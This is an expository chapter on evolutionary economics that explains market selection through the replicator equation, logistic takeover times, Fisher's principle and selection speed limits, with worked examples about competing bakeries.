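# Replicator dynamics, Fisher's principle and the Price equation in economic selection

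## Firms as a population: the background

Evolutionary economics studies how an industry changes as firms that work in different ways grow at different rates. Its models treat the industry like a biological population whose members have lasting differences, with growth in sales or capacity taking the place of reproduction. Firms that grow faster come to make up more of the industry, so its prevailing pricing or production habits can change even if no firm changes its own.

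The theory rests on three pieces of mathematics. The replicator equation gives how fast a firm's market share rises or falls. Fisher's principle, which the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher worked out for living populations, relates the speed of selection to how much the members of a population differ. The Price equation, due to the geneticist George R. Price, splits the change in an industry's average into one part due to firms growing at different rates and another due to changes inside firms. All three use the same few statistical quantities, which can be introduced with the example of a town with two bakeries.

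### What makes an industry a population

In the textbook economics that Sidney Winter (2016) describes in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, a firm behaves like a single rational individual, and the analysis looks for the equilibrium that such firms reach. Differences between firms matter little in this approach, and one representative firm can often stand for the industry. Andersen (2004), in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, traces back to Plato the habit of looking past superficial variation to an underlying type. In population thinking, the variation is essential to the theory, and an unusual firm may matter more than a typical one because its way of working may later prevail.

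This process can start only if firms have ways of working that last. A practice is a repeatable way of operating that a firm keeps over time and that others may copy; evolutionary economists usually call it a "routine". Examples are a standard markup on cost and a rule about who signs off on purchases. Firms keep their practices largely because they cannot work out the best thing to do from scratch every day, and Andersen credits this inertia with keeping firms different from one another. If every firm switched at once to whatever paid best, no differences would be left for growth to act on. Fontanelli (2023) reviews the evidence in *Theories of market selection* and finds that productivity gaps between firms are wide and remarkably persistent, and that industries do not converge on a single best kind of firm.

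A town has two bakeries. Ash Bakery bakes twice a day, so that people on their way home from work can buy fresh bread. Birch Bakery bakes once, before dawn. Ash sells $300,000 worth of bread a year and Birch $700,000. Over the following year Ash grows by 12 percent and Birch by 2 percent, which brings Ash to $336,000, Birch to $714,000 and the town to $1,050,000. Ash's market share, meaning its fraction of total sales, has gone from 30 to 32 percent. Neither bakery has changed how it bakes, yet a larger share of the town's bread now comes from a bakery that bakes twice a day. Economists call this selection. It requires only that Birch grow more slowly than Ash, not that it close or shrink. If both growth rates held, Ash would overtake Birch in the tenth year.

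The example leaves out another way the town's bread could change: Birch could start baking twice a day too. Andersen groups learning, imitation and invention as changes of this kind and separates them from selection, because they alter the firms themselves and not just their relative sizes.

It also assumes that the second baking contributes to Ash's growth, but Ash may be growing simply because it is young. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall compared firms to trees in a forest, which shoot up, tower over their neighbours for a while, then lose vigour and give way. Drawing on this comparison, Andersen warns that ordinary maturing can be mistaken for evolution unless the mix of ages in the population stays the same.

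### From Alchian to Nelson and Winter

The modern version of the idea begins with Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian argued that "maximize profit" cannot guide action in an uncertain world, because each possible action has a range of possible outcomes and these ranges overlap. A firm's survival depends on the profit it actually makes, whatever the reasons for its conduct. To survive, it need only do better than its actual competitors, even if all the firms perform poorly.

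In one of Alchian's examples, wages rise, and every businessman who answers a questionnaire says that he does not adjust his workforce. The firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving, so the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls anyway. An economist can therefore predict the change in the industry without assuming that any firm responds to the higher wages. Alchian accepted that firms sometimes do respond, and he gave imitation a large role. He treated imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

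He also recognized the role of luck. If a million pairs of Parisians toss coins all day, each pair stopping once the winner of the first toss has lost the lead, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years. Someone who met only the leaders of those pairs might credit them with skill. Similarly, a firm's long success is weak evidence of good practices unless one knows how many firms started out.

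Three years later, Milton Friedman made a bolder claim for selection. He argued that, whether habit, chance or something else drives a business, it will prosper when its behaviour happens to match the maximization of returns and lose resources when it does not, so economists may go on treating firms as if they maximized returns. Alchian had claimed much less, as Barnett and Levinthal (2017) point out in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*. Selection among actual firms favours the better ones, which may still fall well short of the best possible. Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection* that selection cannot pick a profit-maximizing firm if the economy contains none.

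In 1952, Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, criticized Alchian and Kenneth Boulding for using biological analogies in economics. According to Levallois (2011), in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, Penrose held that the analogy leaves out human motives and decisions, which any explanation of firms must include, and that it lends their growth an "aura of 'naturalness'", as though nobody could have chosen otherwise. Levallois links the second objection to her distrust of social Darwinism, the use of "survival of the fittest" to justify leaving markets alone. Later in life, Penrose came to praise evolutionary work in economics.

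Her objection applies to anyone who treats the outcome of competition as fixed in advance, because owners can change a practice and legislators can forbid it. It applies much less to the arithmetic of market shares, which move in the same way whether Ash's owner settled on a second baking after months of study or because the oven timer was faulty.

Winter was the first to examine Friedman's argument closely, in his doctoral work at Yale, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter 1964). He built simple formal models of an industry under selection and asked when the survivors would behave like profit maximizers. As he later summarized it, the answer depended on several key assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned.

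Winter then developed a full alternative to the textbook theory of the firm with Richard Nelson, a colleague at the RAND Corporation. Their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) combined a general account of firms' capabilities with simulations of industries in which such firms compete. Their later survey, *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (Nelson and Winter, 2002), describes firms' behaviour as governed by skills and routines shaped by learning and selection. Most of the models in the following chapters derive from the 1982 book.

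Friedman's argument requires selection to work quickly, but Barnett and Levinthal stress that it may not. They cite models by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition among organizations takes a very long time to approach its end state, and a weaker strategy often persists if it became established early. An economist studying an industry may therefore be observing it partway through a slow process.

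### Mean, variance and covariance on two firms

To measure that speed, we use s_i for the market share of firm i, as a fraction, and f_i for its fitness, which here means only its proportional growth rate per year. The table also shows how many times a day each bakery bakes and how many loaves it makes per hour of labour.

| | Ash | Birch | Share-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share (s) | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
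| Fitness (f) | 12% | 2% | 5% |
| Bakings per day | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Loaves per hour of labour | 20 | 24 | 22.8 |

The share-weighted mean counts each firm in proportion to its size:

mean fitness = Σ s_i f_i = 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 5%

The sign Σ means a sum over all the firms. The theory weights growth rates by share because the weighted average, 5 percent, is the rate at which the town's total bread sales grew, from $1,000,000 to $1,050,000. A plain average of the two growth rates would be 7 percent. A firm gains share when it grows faster than the weighted average, as Ash did, and loses share when it grows more slowly, as Birch did.

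The share-weighted variance measures how far the firms spread out around that mean. Take each firm's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares with the same weights:

variance of fitness = Σ s_i (f_i − mean f)² = 0.3 × 7² + 0.7 × (−3)² = 21

The variance of 21 is in squared percentage points because the distances are in percentage points. With growth rates written as decimals (0.12 and 0.02), it is 0.0021. If both bakeries had grown by 5 percent, the variance would have been zero and the shares would not have changed.

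Covariance measures whether two things go together across firms. Call the other thing z, multiply each firm's distance from the mean in fitness by its distance from the mean in z, and average again:

covariance of f and z = Σ s_i (f_i − mean f)(z_i − mean z)

For bakings per day this is 0.3 × 7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−3) × (−0.3) = 2.1, or 0.021 in decimals. It is positive because the bakery with more bakings per day also grows faster. For loaves per hour it is 0.3 × 7 × (−2.8) + 0.7 × (−3) × 1.2 = −8.4, or −0.084. The signs match the changes in the town's averages. With the new shares of 0.32 and 0.68, average bakings per day rose from 1.30 to 1.32 and average loaves per hour fell from 22.80 to 22.72, although neither figure changed within either bakery.

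Two more symbols are useful for studying a practice rather than a single firm. The share of a practice, p, is the fraction of firms in the market, weighted by size, that use it. The growth gap, g, is the yearly growth rate of firms with the practice minus that of firms without it. For the second daily baking, p began at 0.3 and g is 10 percentage points.

### Fitness is not profit or productivity

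Ash, the less productive bakery in the table, is the fitter one because its evening customers keep it growing, even though it needs more labour for each loaf. Higher profit doesn't always mean faster growth either. Suppose Ash makes $30,000 a year and puts all of it into a bigger oven, while Birch makes $105,000 and its owner, who is close to retirement, withdraws all of it. Birch is then less fit than Ash despite being more profitable and more productive.

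Much of the early literature treated these things as the same, and later theory shows why that is a mistake. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which investors decide how much of a firm's uncertain earnings to reinvest and how much to pay out. The policy that maximizes the expected value of the payouts caps the firm's reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Firms that keep more in reserve are more likely to survive, but the expected value of their payouts is lower.

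Profit and fitness coincide under some conditions. In one of Nelson and Winter's models, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, prices are fixed and all firms have access to the same technology. The firms that maximize profit grow fastest and come to dominate the market. This result weakens when prices respond to what firms do, because a firm's profitability then depends on which other firms hold the capital. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in this case.

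Since fitness just means growth, fitter firms gain share by arithmetic, and no evidence could count against this. Evidence can test claims about causes: whether a given practice raises profit or productivity, whether that leads to growth, and how long the advantage lasts.

Those questions apply to autonomous AI operation, in which a firm lets AI systems make and carry out business decisions without a human approving each one. Dropping the approval step might speed up a firm and lower its costs, or it might let costly mistakes through. If the firms that drop it grow faster on balance, how quickly would the practice spread through the market?

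## How market shares follow relative fitness: the replicator equation

When a practice spreads only through the growth of the firms that use it, its speed depends on how much faster those firms grow than others. The replicator equation turns that difference in growth into a change in market share. Silverberg and Verspagen (1995), in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth*, trace the equation to R. A. Fisher's 1930 work on competing species, although the name came later. Fontanelli dates its first formal statement to a 1978 population biology paper by Taylor and Jonker.

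### From growth rates to shares

Let x_i be the yearly sales of firm i and X the sales of the whole market. Each firm grows at its own rate f_i:

dx_i/dt = f_i x_i

Adding these up over all firms and dividing by X gives the market's growth rate, F = Σ s_i f_i. This is the share-weighted mean fitness, which was 5 percent in the bakery table.

A firm's share is the ratio x_i/X. A ratio grows at the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom, so the share grows at the rate f_i − F. Multiplying by the share itself gives the replicator equation:

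ds_i/dt = s_i (f_i − F)

Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019) derive the replicator equation the same way in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*. The derivation does not involve prices, customers or rivalry. Heinrich, Yang and Dai (2020) point out in *Levels of structural change* that the equation is an identity as long as fitness simply means growth.

For yearly data the exact version is

next year's s_i = s_i (1 + f_i) / (1 + F)

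For Ash Bakery this is 0.3 × 1.12 / 1.05 = 0.32, the figure found earlier by counting dollars. The continuous equation, applied in one step to a whole year, gives a gain of 2.1 percentage points instead of 2. The difference comes from compounding and is small at ordinary growth rates.

### Relative fitness, absent firms and a rising average

Market shares change only when firms differ in fitness. If a new housing estate adds 3 points to the growth of both bakeries, F also rises by 3 points and f_i − F does not change. A firm can therefore lose share while it grows, as Birch does, or gain share while it shrinks, if its rivals shrink faster. For the same reason, the equation does not determine the size of the market, and Silverberg and Verspagen note that this requires a separate equation.

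A firm or practice with a share of zero stays at zero whatever its fitness, because the equation multiplies its fitness advantage by its current share. If no bakery in town bakes twice a day, evening demand will not spread the practice until somebody tries it. Rare practices can grow, but they gain share slowly at first. At a share of 0.1 percent, an advantage of 10 percentage points over the average adds only 0.01 percentage points in a year.

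The average, F, also rises as fast-growing firms gain market share, so a firm whose own growth stays constant is compared with a higher average. Suppose the town has a third bakery, Cedar, which grows by 6 percent a year and is too small to affect the totals. Cedar gains share while the market grows by 5 percent. After five years, Ash holds more than 40 percent of the market and the average passes 6 percent, so Cedar begins to lose share even though its own growth has not changed.

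Writing the equation in terms of cost makes this plainer. Cantner and colleagues assume that each firm grows at a rate proportional to its profit per unit, the market price minus its unit cost. All firms sell at one price, so the price cancels, and a firm's share grows at a rate proportional to the gap between the industry's average cost and its own. If a 10-cent gap raises a firm's share by 10 percent a year, a bakery that makes a loaf for 90 cents gains share at that rate while the average is a dollar. Once the average falls to 92 cents, the bakery's share grows by only 2 percent a year.

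### Two practices and the S-curve

To follow a practice instead of a firm, sort the market into users, with share p and growth rate f_A, and non-users, with share 1 − p and growth rate f_B. The growth gap g is f_A − f_B. The mean is F = p f_A + (1 − p) f_B, so users beat the mean by (1 − p) g, and the replicator equation becomes

dp/dt = g p (1 − p)

The equation includes the factor p because users can grow only from what they already have, and the factor 1 − p because they can gain share only from non-users. With a gap of 10 points, the practice gains about 0.1 percentage points a year when its share is 1 percent, 2.5 points at 50 percent, and 0.1 points again near 99 percent.

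The solution is easiest to see in the odds, p/(1 − p), which are the users' sales divided by the non-users' sales. The top grows at f_A and the bottom at f_B, so the odds grow exponentially at rate g, and their natural logarithm rises by g every year in a straight line. Turning the odds back into a share gives

p(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_0)/p_0) e^(−gt))

where p_0 is the starting share. This is the logistic curve, shaped like a flattened S. The takeover time from p_0 to a later share p_1 is the change in log odds divided by the growth gap:

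takeover time = [ln(p_1/(1 − p_1)) − ln(p_0/(1 − p_0))] / g

At a market share of 1 percent, the odds are 1 to 99, and at 50 percent they are even. The log odds must therefore rise by ln 99, or about 4.6. If they rise by g = 0.10 a year, this takes 46 years.

| Share of the practice | Rise in log odds | Years at g = 0.02 | Years at g = 0.10 | Years at g = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 2.31 | 116 | 23 | 8 |
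| 1% to 10% | 2.40 | 120 | 24 | 8 |
| 10% to 50% | 2.20 | 110 | 22 | 7 |
| 50% to 90% | 2.20 | 110 | 22 | 7 |

A practice's share takes slightly longer to grow from 1 to 10 percent than from 10 to 50 percent, though the first increase is less than a quarter the size of the second. Early growth is therefore hard to see. With a 10-point gap, a practice that starts at 1 percent reaches only 2.7 percent after ten years.

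When growth rates are yearly percentages, the exact formula replaces g with ln((1 + f_A)/(1 + f_B)). For growth rates of 12 and 2 percent, this equals 0.0935, which increases the calculated time from 46 years to 49.

All these figures rely on the strong assumption that g stays constant for decades. This fails if non-users copy the practice, or if its advantage changes as it becomes common. It can fail even without either, because f_A is an average over all users and rises as the fastest-growing users make up more of their group.

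New technologies often replace old ones along S-curves, and *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) cites a literature on this running from Edwin Mansfield in 1961 through John Fisher (not the statistician) and Robert Pry in 1971. These curves are poor evidence for selection, because simple contagion leads to the same logistic formula with a rate of copying in place of g. Mansfield's model is one of contagion, in which firms adopt a technology because others have. A smooth curve can also hide what happens to individual firms. When Silverberg, Dosi and Orsenigo (1988) simulated competing firms in *Innovation, Diversity and Diffusion*, the new technology spread along a nearly logistic curve while the firms gained and lost market share in a complicated pattern.

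### Why the mean must be weighted

Some papers print the equation with F as the unweighted average of the firms' fitnesses. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) does so in its review of earlier theory. This is a mistake because the shares always sum to one, so their changes must sum to zero. The changes sum to Σ s_i f_i − F Σ s_i, which equals Σ s_i f_i − F, and this is zero only if F is the share-weighted mean.

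In the bakery town, the plain average of 12 and 2 percent is 7 percent. With that average, Ash would gain 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points of share and Birch would lose 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the shares would add up to only 98 percent. Using the plain average can also reverse a prediction. Cedar's 6 percent growth is below the plain average, which implies that it loses share from the start, but it actually gains share for five years.

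### The quasi-replicator

Models that simulate an industry need a rule that produces growth from something else, and most evolutionary ones now use a close relative of the replicator equation:

next period's s_i = s_i [1 + χ (a_i − ā)/ā]

Here a_i is a measure of the firm's competitiveness, usually its productivity, and ā is the share-weighted mean of that measure. The constant χ (chi) determines how strongly an advantage in competitiveness affects market share. Silverberg and colleagues used a rule of this kind in their 1988 simulations, where competitiveness could combine factors such as price and delivery delay. Metcalfe (1994) applied replicator dynamics to a population of competing firms in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*.

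The speed of selection depends on χ. Porcile Meirelles (2012), in *Apresentação*, the introduction to a reprint of the 1988 paper, relates χ to institutions. Formal or informal rules that keep a strong firm from pressing its advantage slow the concentration of the market. Fontanelli also relates χ to customers' search and switching costs and their ignorance of what rival firms offer. For two practices, the growth gap g is roughly χ times the proportional gap in productivity. If χ is 1, a 10 percent productivity advantage gives g = 0.10, and the more productive practice goes from 1 to 50 percent of the market in about 46 years. If χ is 0.2, this takes about 230 years.

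This rule can be wrong, unlike the identity it comes from. Ash makes 20 loaves per hour of labour and the town's average is 22.8, so with χ = 1 the rule predicts that Ash's share will fall from 30 to 26 percent, but the share actually rises to 32 percent.

The "quasi" has two explanations. Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito (2015), in *The footprint of evolutionary processes of learning and selection*, point out that a true replicator equation keeps every share between zero and one, but this one can make a share negative. With χ = 2, that happens to any firm less than half as productive as the average. The modeller then removes the firm and rescales the other firms' shares. Fontanelli attributes the name to the minimum share that modellers usually impose, below which a firm goes bankrupt.

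Simulations by Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito show that such a model needs rules for entry, exit and learning as well as selection. They start with 150 equal firms. Any firm whose share drops below 0.1 percent closes, and an entrant replaces it with a productivity drawn at random around the industry's average. Under the same selection rule, the average firm is about 21 periods old when existing firms never improve and all novelty comes from entrants, but about 5 periods old when existing firms do improve and the better ones improve faster.

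### What the equation omits

The replicator equation leaves out entry, because a share of zero cannot grow. It also leaves out exit, because a failing firm's share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, whereas a real bakery closes when it can no longer pay the rent. Growth in the equation is also steady, so a practice with a positive g is certain to prevail even if only one small firm uses it. In a real market, that firm may have a fire or lose a lawsuit in its second year.

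The equation also has no limit on capacity. Ash can keep growing 12 percent a year only if it can always find another oven and baker. Heinrich and colleagues give a variant that multiplies growth by a factor that shrinks to zero as a sector fills up. They leave it out of their estimates, partly because such limits are hard to measure.

When suppliers are tied to particular customers, the replicator identity still holds among them, but a supplier's own efficiency no longer determines its growth. Cantner and colleagues simulate chains in which each producer buys from one fixed supplier, as if each bakery had its own mill. A mill's sales then follow those of its bakery. Consumers choose among finished products, so the chain with the lowest total cost wins, and it can win even if its mill is less efficient than rival mills. In one simulation with three firms at each of three stages, the average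 cost at an earlier stage rose as the winning chain took over. The result depends on fixed partnerships, and when Cantner and colleagues allow firms to switch partners, selection among suppliers returns.

### Luck and foresight as rival explanations

Because the replicator equation is arithmetic, it holds even in an industry where all growth is luck. Evolutionary economists also claim that differences in growth last for a while and come from how firms work. Fontanelli sorts theories of market selection into three families. Evolutionary models are one, and the other two explain the same changes in market share differently.

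One family of models is named after the economist Herbert Simon and starts from Robert Gibrat's 1931 assumption that each firm's size changes every year by a random percentage unrelated to its size. The logarithm of size then follows a random walk. Over time the sizes spread out into a lognormal distribution, with many small firms and a few large ones, and the inequality keeps widening. If Ash and Birch had started as equals and grown at random rates, one would probably be well ahead after thirty years. Its share would have obeyed the replicator equation at every step, even though its baking schedule had no effect on its growth.

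Simon and Charles Bonini added a tendency for firms that have won business to win more. The process resembles drawing balls from an urn in which each firm has its own colour. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, which represents a new piece of business. A firm's chance of winning business equals its share, so every firm has the same expected growth rate, but early luck persists. If two firms start with one ball each, the winner of the first draw has a two-in-three chance of winning the second. When new firms also keep arriving, sizes settle into a Pareto distribution, which has more very large firms than the lognormal and better fits the firms of a whole country.

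Under pure Gibrat growth, a firm's growth this year does not help predict its growth next year, whereas in the replicator with fixed fitness it predicts it perfectly. Gibrat's rule also makes growth equally variable for firms of every size, but small firms' growth is in fact more variable. Fontanelli notes that the quasi-replicator correctly makes large firms' growth less variable, because a large firm pulls the weighted average towards itself and so stays close to it. A 2022 model by Fontanelli and co-authors combines the two approaches by giving firms opportunities at random in proportion to their size, then letting their relative productivity determine whether these become gains or losses.

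The third family consists of rational-equilibrium models, in which firms look ahead and choose whether to enter, how much to produce and when to quit. In Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 model, a new firm does not know how efficient it is. It learns from its results and shrinks or closes if they are bad. In Hugo Hopenhayn's 1992 model, a firm's productivity keeps changing, and the firm stays only while its productivity is above a threshold. In Marc Melitz's 2003 model, opening a country to trade raises that threshold, so the least productive firms close and sales move to more productive ones.

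Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito object that in such models selection never operates, because it is "anticipated in the heads of the agents". They have a point about the speed of selection. Melitz's model compares an industry before and after trade opens, and productivity sets each firm's size rather than its growth rate, so the model gives no takeover time. But owners do close firms because they expect losses, and entrepreneurs do stay out of markets that look unpromising, and the replicator equation represents neither decision.

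The families also disagree about how competition relates to concentration. In the equilibrium models, high fixed costs keep firms out, so concentration is higher where competition is weaker. In the evolutionary and Simon-type models, stronger competition shifts market share to the leaders sooner, and concentration rises. Rising concentration alone therefore doesn't show whether competition has weakened or intensified.

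## Why the speed of selection depends on variance: Fisher's principle

The replicator equation gives the change in one firm's share. Combining these changes across firms shows how quickly the whole industry changes. When fitnesses are fixed, selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the share-weighted variance of fitness, so average fitness rises faster when firms differ more widely. Metcalfe applied this result from biology to competing firms and called it Fisher's principle.

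### From shares to the average

Suppose that every firm's growth rate f_i stays fixed. The average, F = Σ s_i f_i, can then change only because the shares change:

dF/dt = Σ f_i ds_i/dt = Σ s_i f_i (f_i − F)

The share movements s_i (f_i − F) add up to zero, because one firm's gain is another's loss. Subtracting F times their sum therefore changes nothing, and it leaves

dF/dt = Σ s_i (f_i − F)² = Var(f)

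The square appears because a firm's distance from the average determines both how fast the firm's share changes and how much each point of share moves the average. Below-average firms also contribute, since the average rises when they lose share.

Take a second town with three bakeries, Dogwood, Elm and Fir.

| | Market share | Growth | Distance from mean | Share × distance² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
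| Dogwood | 0.5 | 2% | −2.5 points | 0.0003125 |
| Elm | 0.3 | 5% | +0.5 points | 0.0000075 |
| Fir | 0.2 | 10% | +5.5 points | 0.0006050 |

Mean growth, F, is 4.5 percent and the last column sums to a variance of 0.000925, so mean growth rises by about 0.09 percentage points a year. With yearly compounding, the exact rise is the variance divided by 1 + F, which is 0.000885, or 0.0885 percentage points.

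Fir accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, though it has only a fifth of the market. If Fir held only 1 percent and Dogwood 69 percent, the variance would drop to 0.00024 and the average would rise about a quarter as fast. Doubling every firm's distance from the mean would make the average rise four times as fast. The number of firms does not enter the formula, so the average would rise more slowly among a hundred bakeries that all grow at about the same rate than among these three.

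Metcalfe and Ramlogan (2006), in *Creative Destruction and the Measurement of Productivity Change*, conclude that an economy in which everyone behaves identically cannot develop. This is true of development by selection, but identical firms could still improve if they all learned the same thing at once. Market shares would not contribute to that improvement.

### The covariance rule and unit costs

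The same steps work for any trait z that stays fixed within each firm, such as its cost per loaf or its number of bakings per day. Write Z for the share-weighted mean of the trait. Then

dZ/dt = Σ z_i s_i (f_i − F) = Cov(z, f)

Fisher's principle is the special case in which the trait is fitness itself, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. In the town of Ash and Birch, the covariance with growth was 0.021 for bakings per day and −0.084 for loaves per hour. Dividing by 1.05 to allow for compounding gives a rise of 0.02 and a fall of 0.08, the same changes found earlier by recalculating the averages.

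Economists usually care more about cost than about growth rates, and Metcalfe's approach leads to a simple rule for unit costs. Suppose, as before, that all firms sell at one price and grow in proportion to their profit per unit. With δ (delta) for the constant of proportion and c_i for a firm's unit cost, the covariance rule becomes

rate of change of average unit cost = Cov(c, f) = −δ Var(c)

Suppose a loaf sells for a dollar and costs 98 cents to make at Dogwood, 95 at Elm and 90 at Fir. With δ equal to 1 per dollar per year, these costs produce the growth rates in the table. The average loaf costs 95.5 cents to make, and selection lowers that average by about 0.09 cents a year, although Fir's cost is 5.5 cents below it. If each cent of profit produced three times as much growth, the average cost would fall three times as fast.

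This rule holds only if growth depends on cost in the way assumed. If Fir's owner took the profits out of the business and Fir stopped growing, costs would vary as much as before, but their covariance with growth would change. A trait can also spread without helping anyone. If Fir happened to use green paper bags, green bags would spread as Fir grew. Metcalfe and Ramlogan point out that selection works on bundles of characteristics, any one of which may help, hinder or make no difference.

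Metcalfe was particularly interested in increasing returns, where a firm's costs fall as its output grows. The covariance then captures only the part of the fall in average cost that comes from shifts in firms' shares. Even when each firm's costs are fixed, the current variance gives only the current speed of selection. Metcalfe related the change in each moment of the distribution (the mean, the variance and so on) to higher moments, so a forecast also has to include how the variance changes. A later chapter explains this.

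### A speed limit for any practice

A correlation always lies between −1 and 1, so a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. (The standard deviation, sd, is the square root of the variance.) The average of any fixed trait therefore has a maximum speed under selection:

|dZ/dt| ≤ sd(z) × sd(f)

Physicists published several versions of this limit in 2022, including García-Pintos (2022), in *Limits on the Evolutionary Rates of Biological Traits*. For a practice, let z be 1 for firms that use it and 0 for firms that do not. The mean of z is then the practice's share p, and its variance is p(1 − p), so

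dp/dt ≤ √(p(1 − p)) × sd(f)

This limit depends only on the practice's current share and the spread of growth rates across the industry, so it holds regardless of what the practice does or which firms use it.

In the three-bakery town, sd(f) is 3.04 percentage points. If only Fir takes orders by phone, the limit for that practice is 0.4 × 3.04, or about 1.2 points of share a year. It actually gains 1.1 points, and its correlation with growth is 0.90. If only Elm delivers, the limit for delivery is 1.4 points a year, but it gains only 0.15 points because Elm grows at nearly the average rate. Delivery has a correlation of 0.11 with growth.

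García-Pintos notes that a trait reaches the limit when it is linearly related to growth. For a practice, this means all users grow at one rate and all non-users at another. The limit then equals g p(1 − p), the speed given by the S-curve equation.

Adachi, Iritani and Hamazaki (2022), in *Universal constraint on nonlinear population dynamics*, convert the limit on speed into a minimum time. If a trait's speed is measured in standard deviations per year, its inverse is the number of years the average needs to move by one standard deviation. With an sd(f) of 3.04 points, this is at least 33 years for every trait in the town, whether cost per loaf or counter length. Adachi and colleagues equate the upper limit on speed with Crow's index of opportunity for selection, which biologists already use. The word "opportunity" fits because widely varying growth rates allow a practice to spread quickly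 but do not mean that any particular practice will.

The limit covers selection alone. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2022) adds mutation, which lets members of a population change type, as firms do when they switch practices. It shows that the speed at which a trait changes can differ from its speed under selection alone by no more than a quantity that measures the strength of switching. In simulations with selection far stronger than mutation, this gave a tighter limit than the ordinary one while the population was still far from its final mix. A practice that firms readily copy can therefore spread faster than the variance of their growth rates alone would allow.

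### The minimum time

The speed limit also gives the shortest time in which selection could take a practice from a share p_0 to a share p_1. As p changes, the quantity 2 arcsin √p, an angle in radians, changes at the rate (dp/dt)/√(p(1 − p)). The speed limit caps this rate at sd(f). The angle must therefore grow by the full difference between its starting and final values at no more than sd(f) a year:

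minimum time = [2 arcsin √p_1 − 2 arcsin √p_0] / sd(f)

If sd(f) varies over the period, its average over time takes its place.

| Share of the practice | Change in angle | Minimum years, sd(f) = 0.05 | Minimum years, sd(f) = 0.10 | Minimum years, sd(f) = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.44 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.93 | 18.5 | 9.3 | 4.6 |
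| 50% to 90% | 0.93 | 18.5 | 9.3 | 4.6 |

With a standard deviation of 10 points, a practice needs at least 13.7 years to go from 1 to 50 percent of the market. The S-curve with a constant growth gap of 10 points took 46 years because that gap produces a smaller standard deviation. It is about 1 point when 1 percent of the market uses the practice, and rises to 5 points at 50 percent. The standard deviation averages 2.98 points over the 46 years, and putting that average into the formula gives 46 years again.

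A practice could spread in the minimum of 13.7 years only if it accounted for all the variance in growth at every stage. Its users would have to outgrow everyone else by about 100 points a year when its share was 1 percent, by 33 points at 10 percent and by 20 points at 50 percent. A lead of 100 points is hard to imagine for an ordinary business practice. The formula therefore gives only a lower bound on the time a practice takes to spread, and that bound is very low while the practice is rare. We can use it to reject a claim that selection alone spread something in three years, but not to forecast that a practice will take over in fourteen.

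The angle has a geometric meaning, which Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, explains with a measure of distance that also goes back to Fisher. In the Fisher metric, the squared speed of a set of shares is

Σ (ds_i/dt)² / s_i

Dividing by s_i makes changes in small shares count for more. A practice that grows from 1 to 2 percent of the market covers about four times the distance of one that grows from 50 to 51 percent. Substituting the replicator equation into the formula gives Σ s_i (f_i − F)², the variance of fitness. This is the squared speed, so the market as a whole moves at a speed of exactly sd(f), the standard deviation of fitness.

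If each firm has the coordinate √s_i, the squares of the coordinates add up to one, so the market is a point on a sphere of radius one. The Fisher distance between two points is twice the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. With only two groups, users and non-users, the market lies on a quarter of a circle, and its Fisher distance from the end where nobody uses the practice is 2 arcsin √p. The minimum time is thus a distance divided by a speed. Real markets take longer because some of their movement doesn't change the practice's share, as when Elm gains share from Dogwood and neither takes phone orders.

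Baez's theorem and the speed limit hold even when each type's fitness depends on how common all the types are, but average fitness need not rise in that case. In the slides for a talk with the same title, Baez uses the example of a lizard species in which orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow and yellow beat orange. The colours can replace one another in an endless cycle, with plenty of variance in fitness but no lasting improvement.

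### What Fisher meant in 1930

Fisher presented his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in a 1930 book, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. It states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, and he compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. For about forty years, most biologists took it as a formula for the total change in a population's mean fitness. Read that way it is generally false, because fitnesses do not stay fixed. When they change, a second term appears:

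dF/dt = Var(f) + Σ s_i df_i/dt

In a market, the second term can cancel the first completely. Suppose total bread sales in Ash and Birch's town stop growing. The share-weighted average growth rate must then be zero every year. Ash might grow by 7 percent while Birch shrinks by 3 percent, so the gap is still 10 points and the variance is still 0.0021. Ash's share still rises, from 30 to 32.1 percent in the first year. Selection raises the average by 0.21 points a year. But as Ash takes up more of the market, competition gets tougher and lowers the average by the same amount.

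Price (1972), in *Fisher’s ‘fundamental theorem’ made clear*, split the change in mean fitness into a part due to natural selection and a part due to changes in the environment. He argued that Fisher had meant only the first part, and showed that the theorem is correct for it. His evidence included passages where Fisher wrote of the increase "ascribable to natural selection". He blamed the long confusion on Fisher's writing, in which he found many misprints, missing explanations and contradictions. Warren Ewens gave a full proof along the same lines in 1989.

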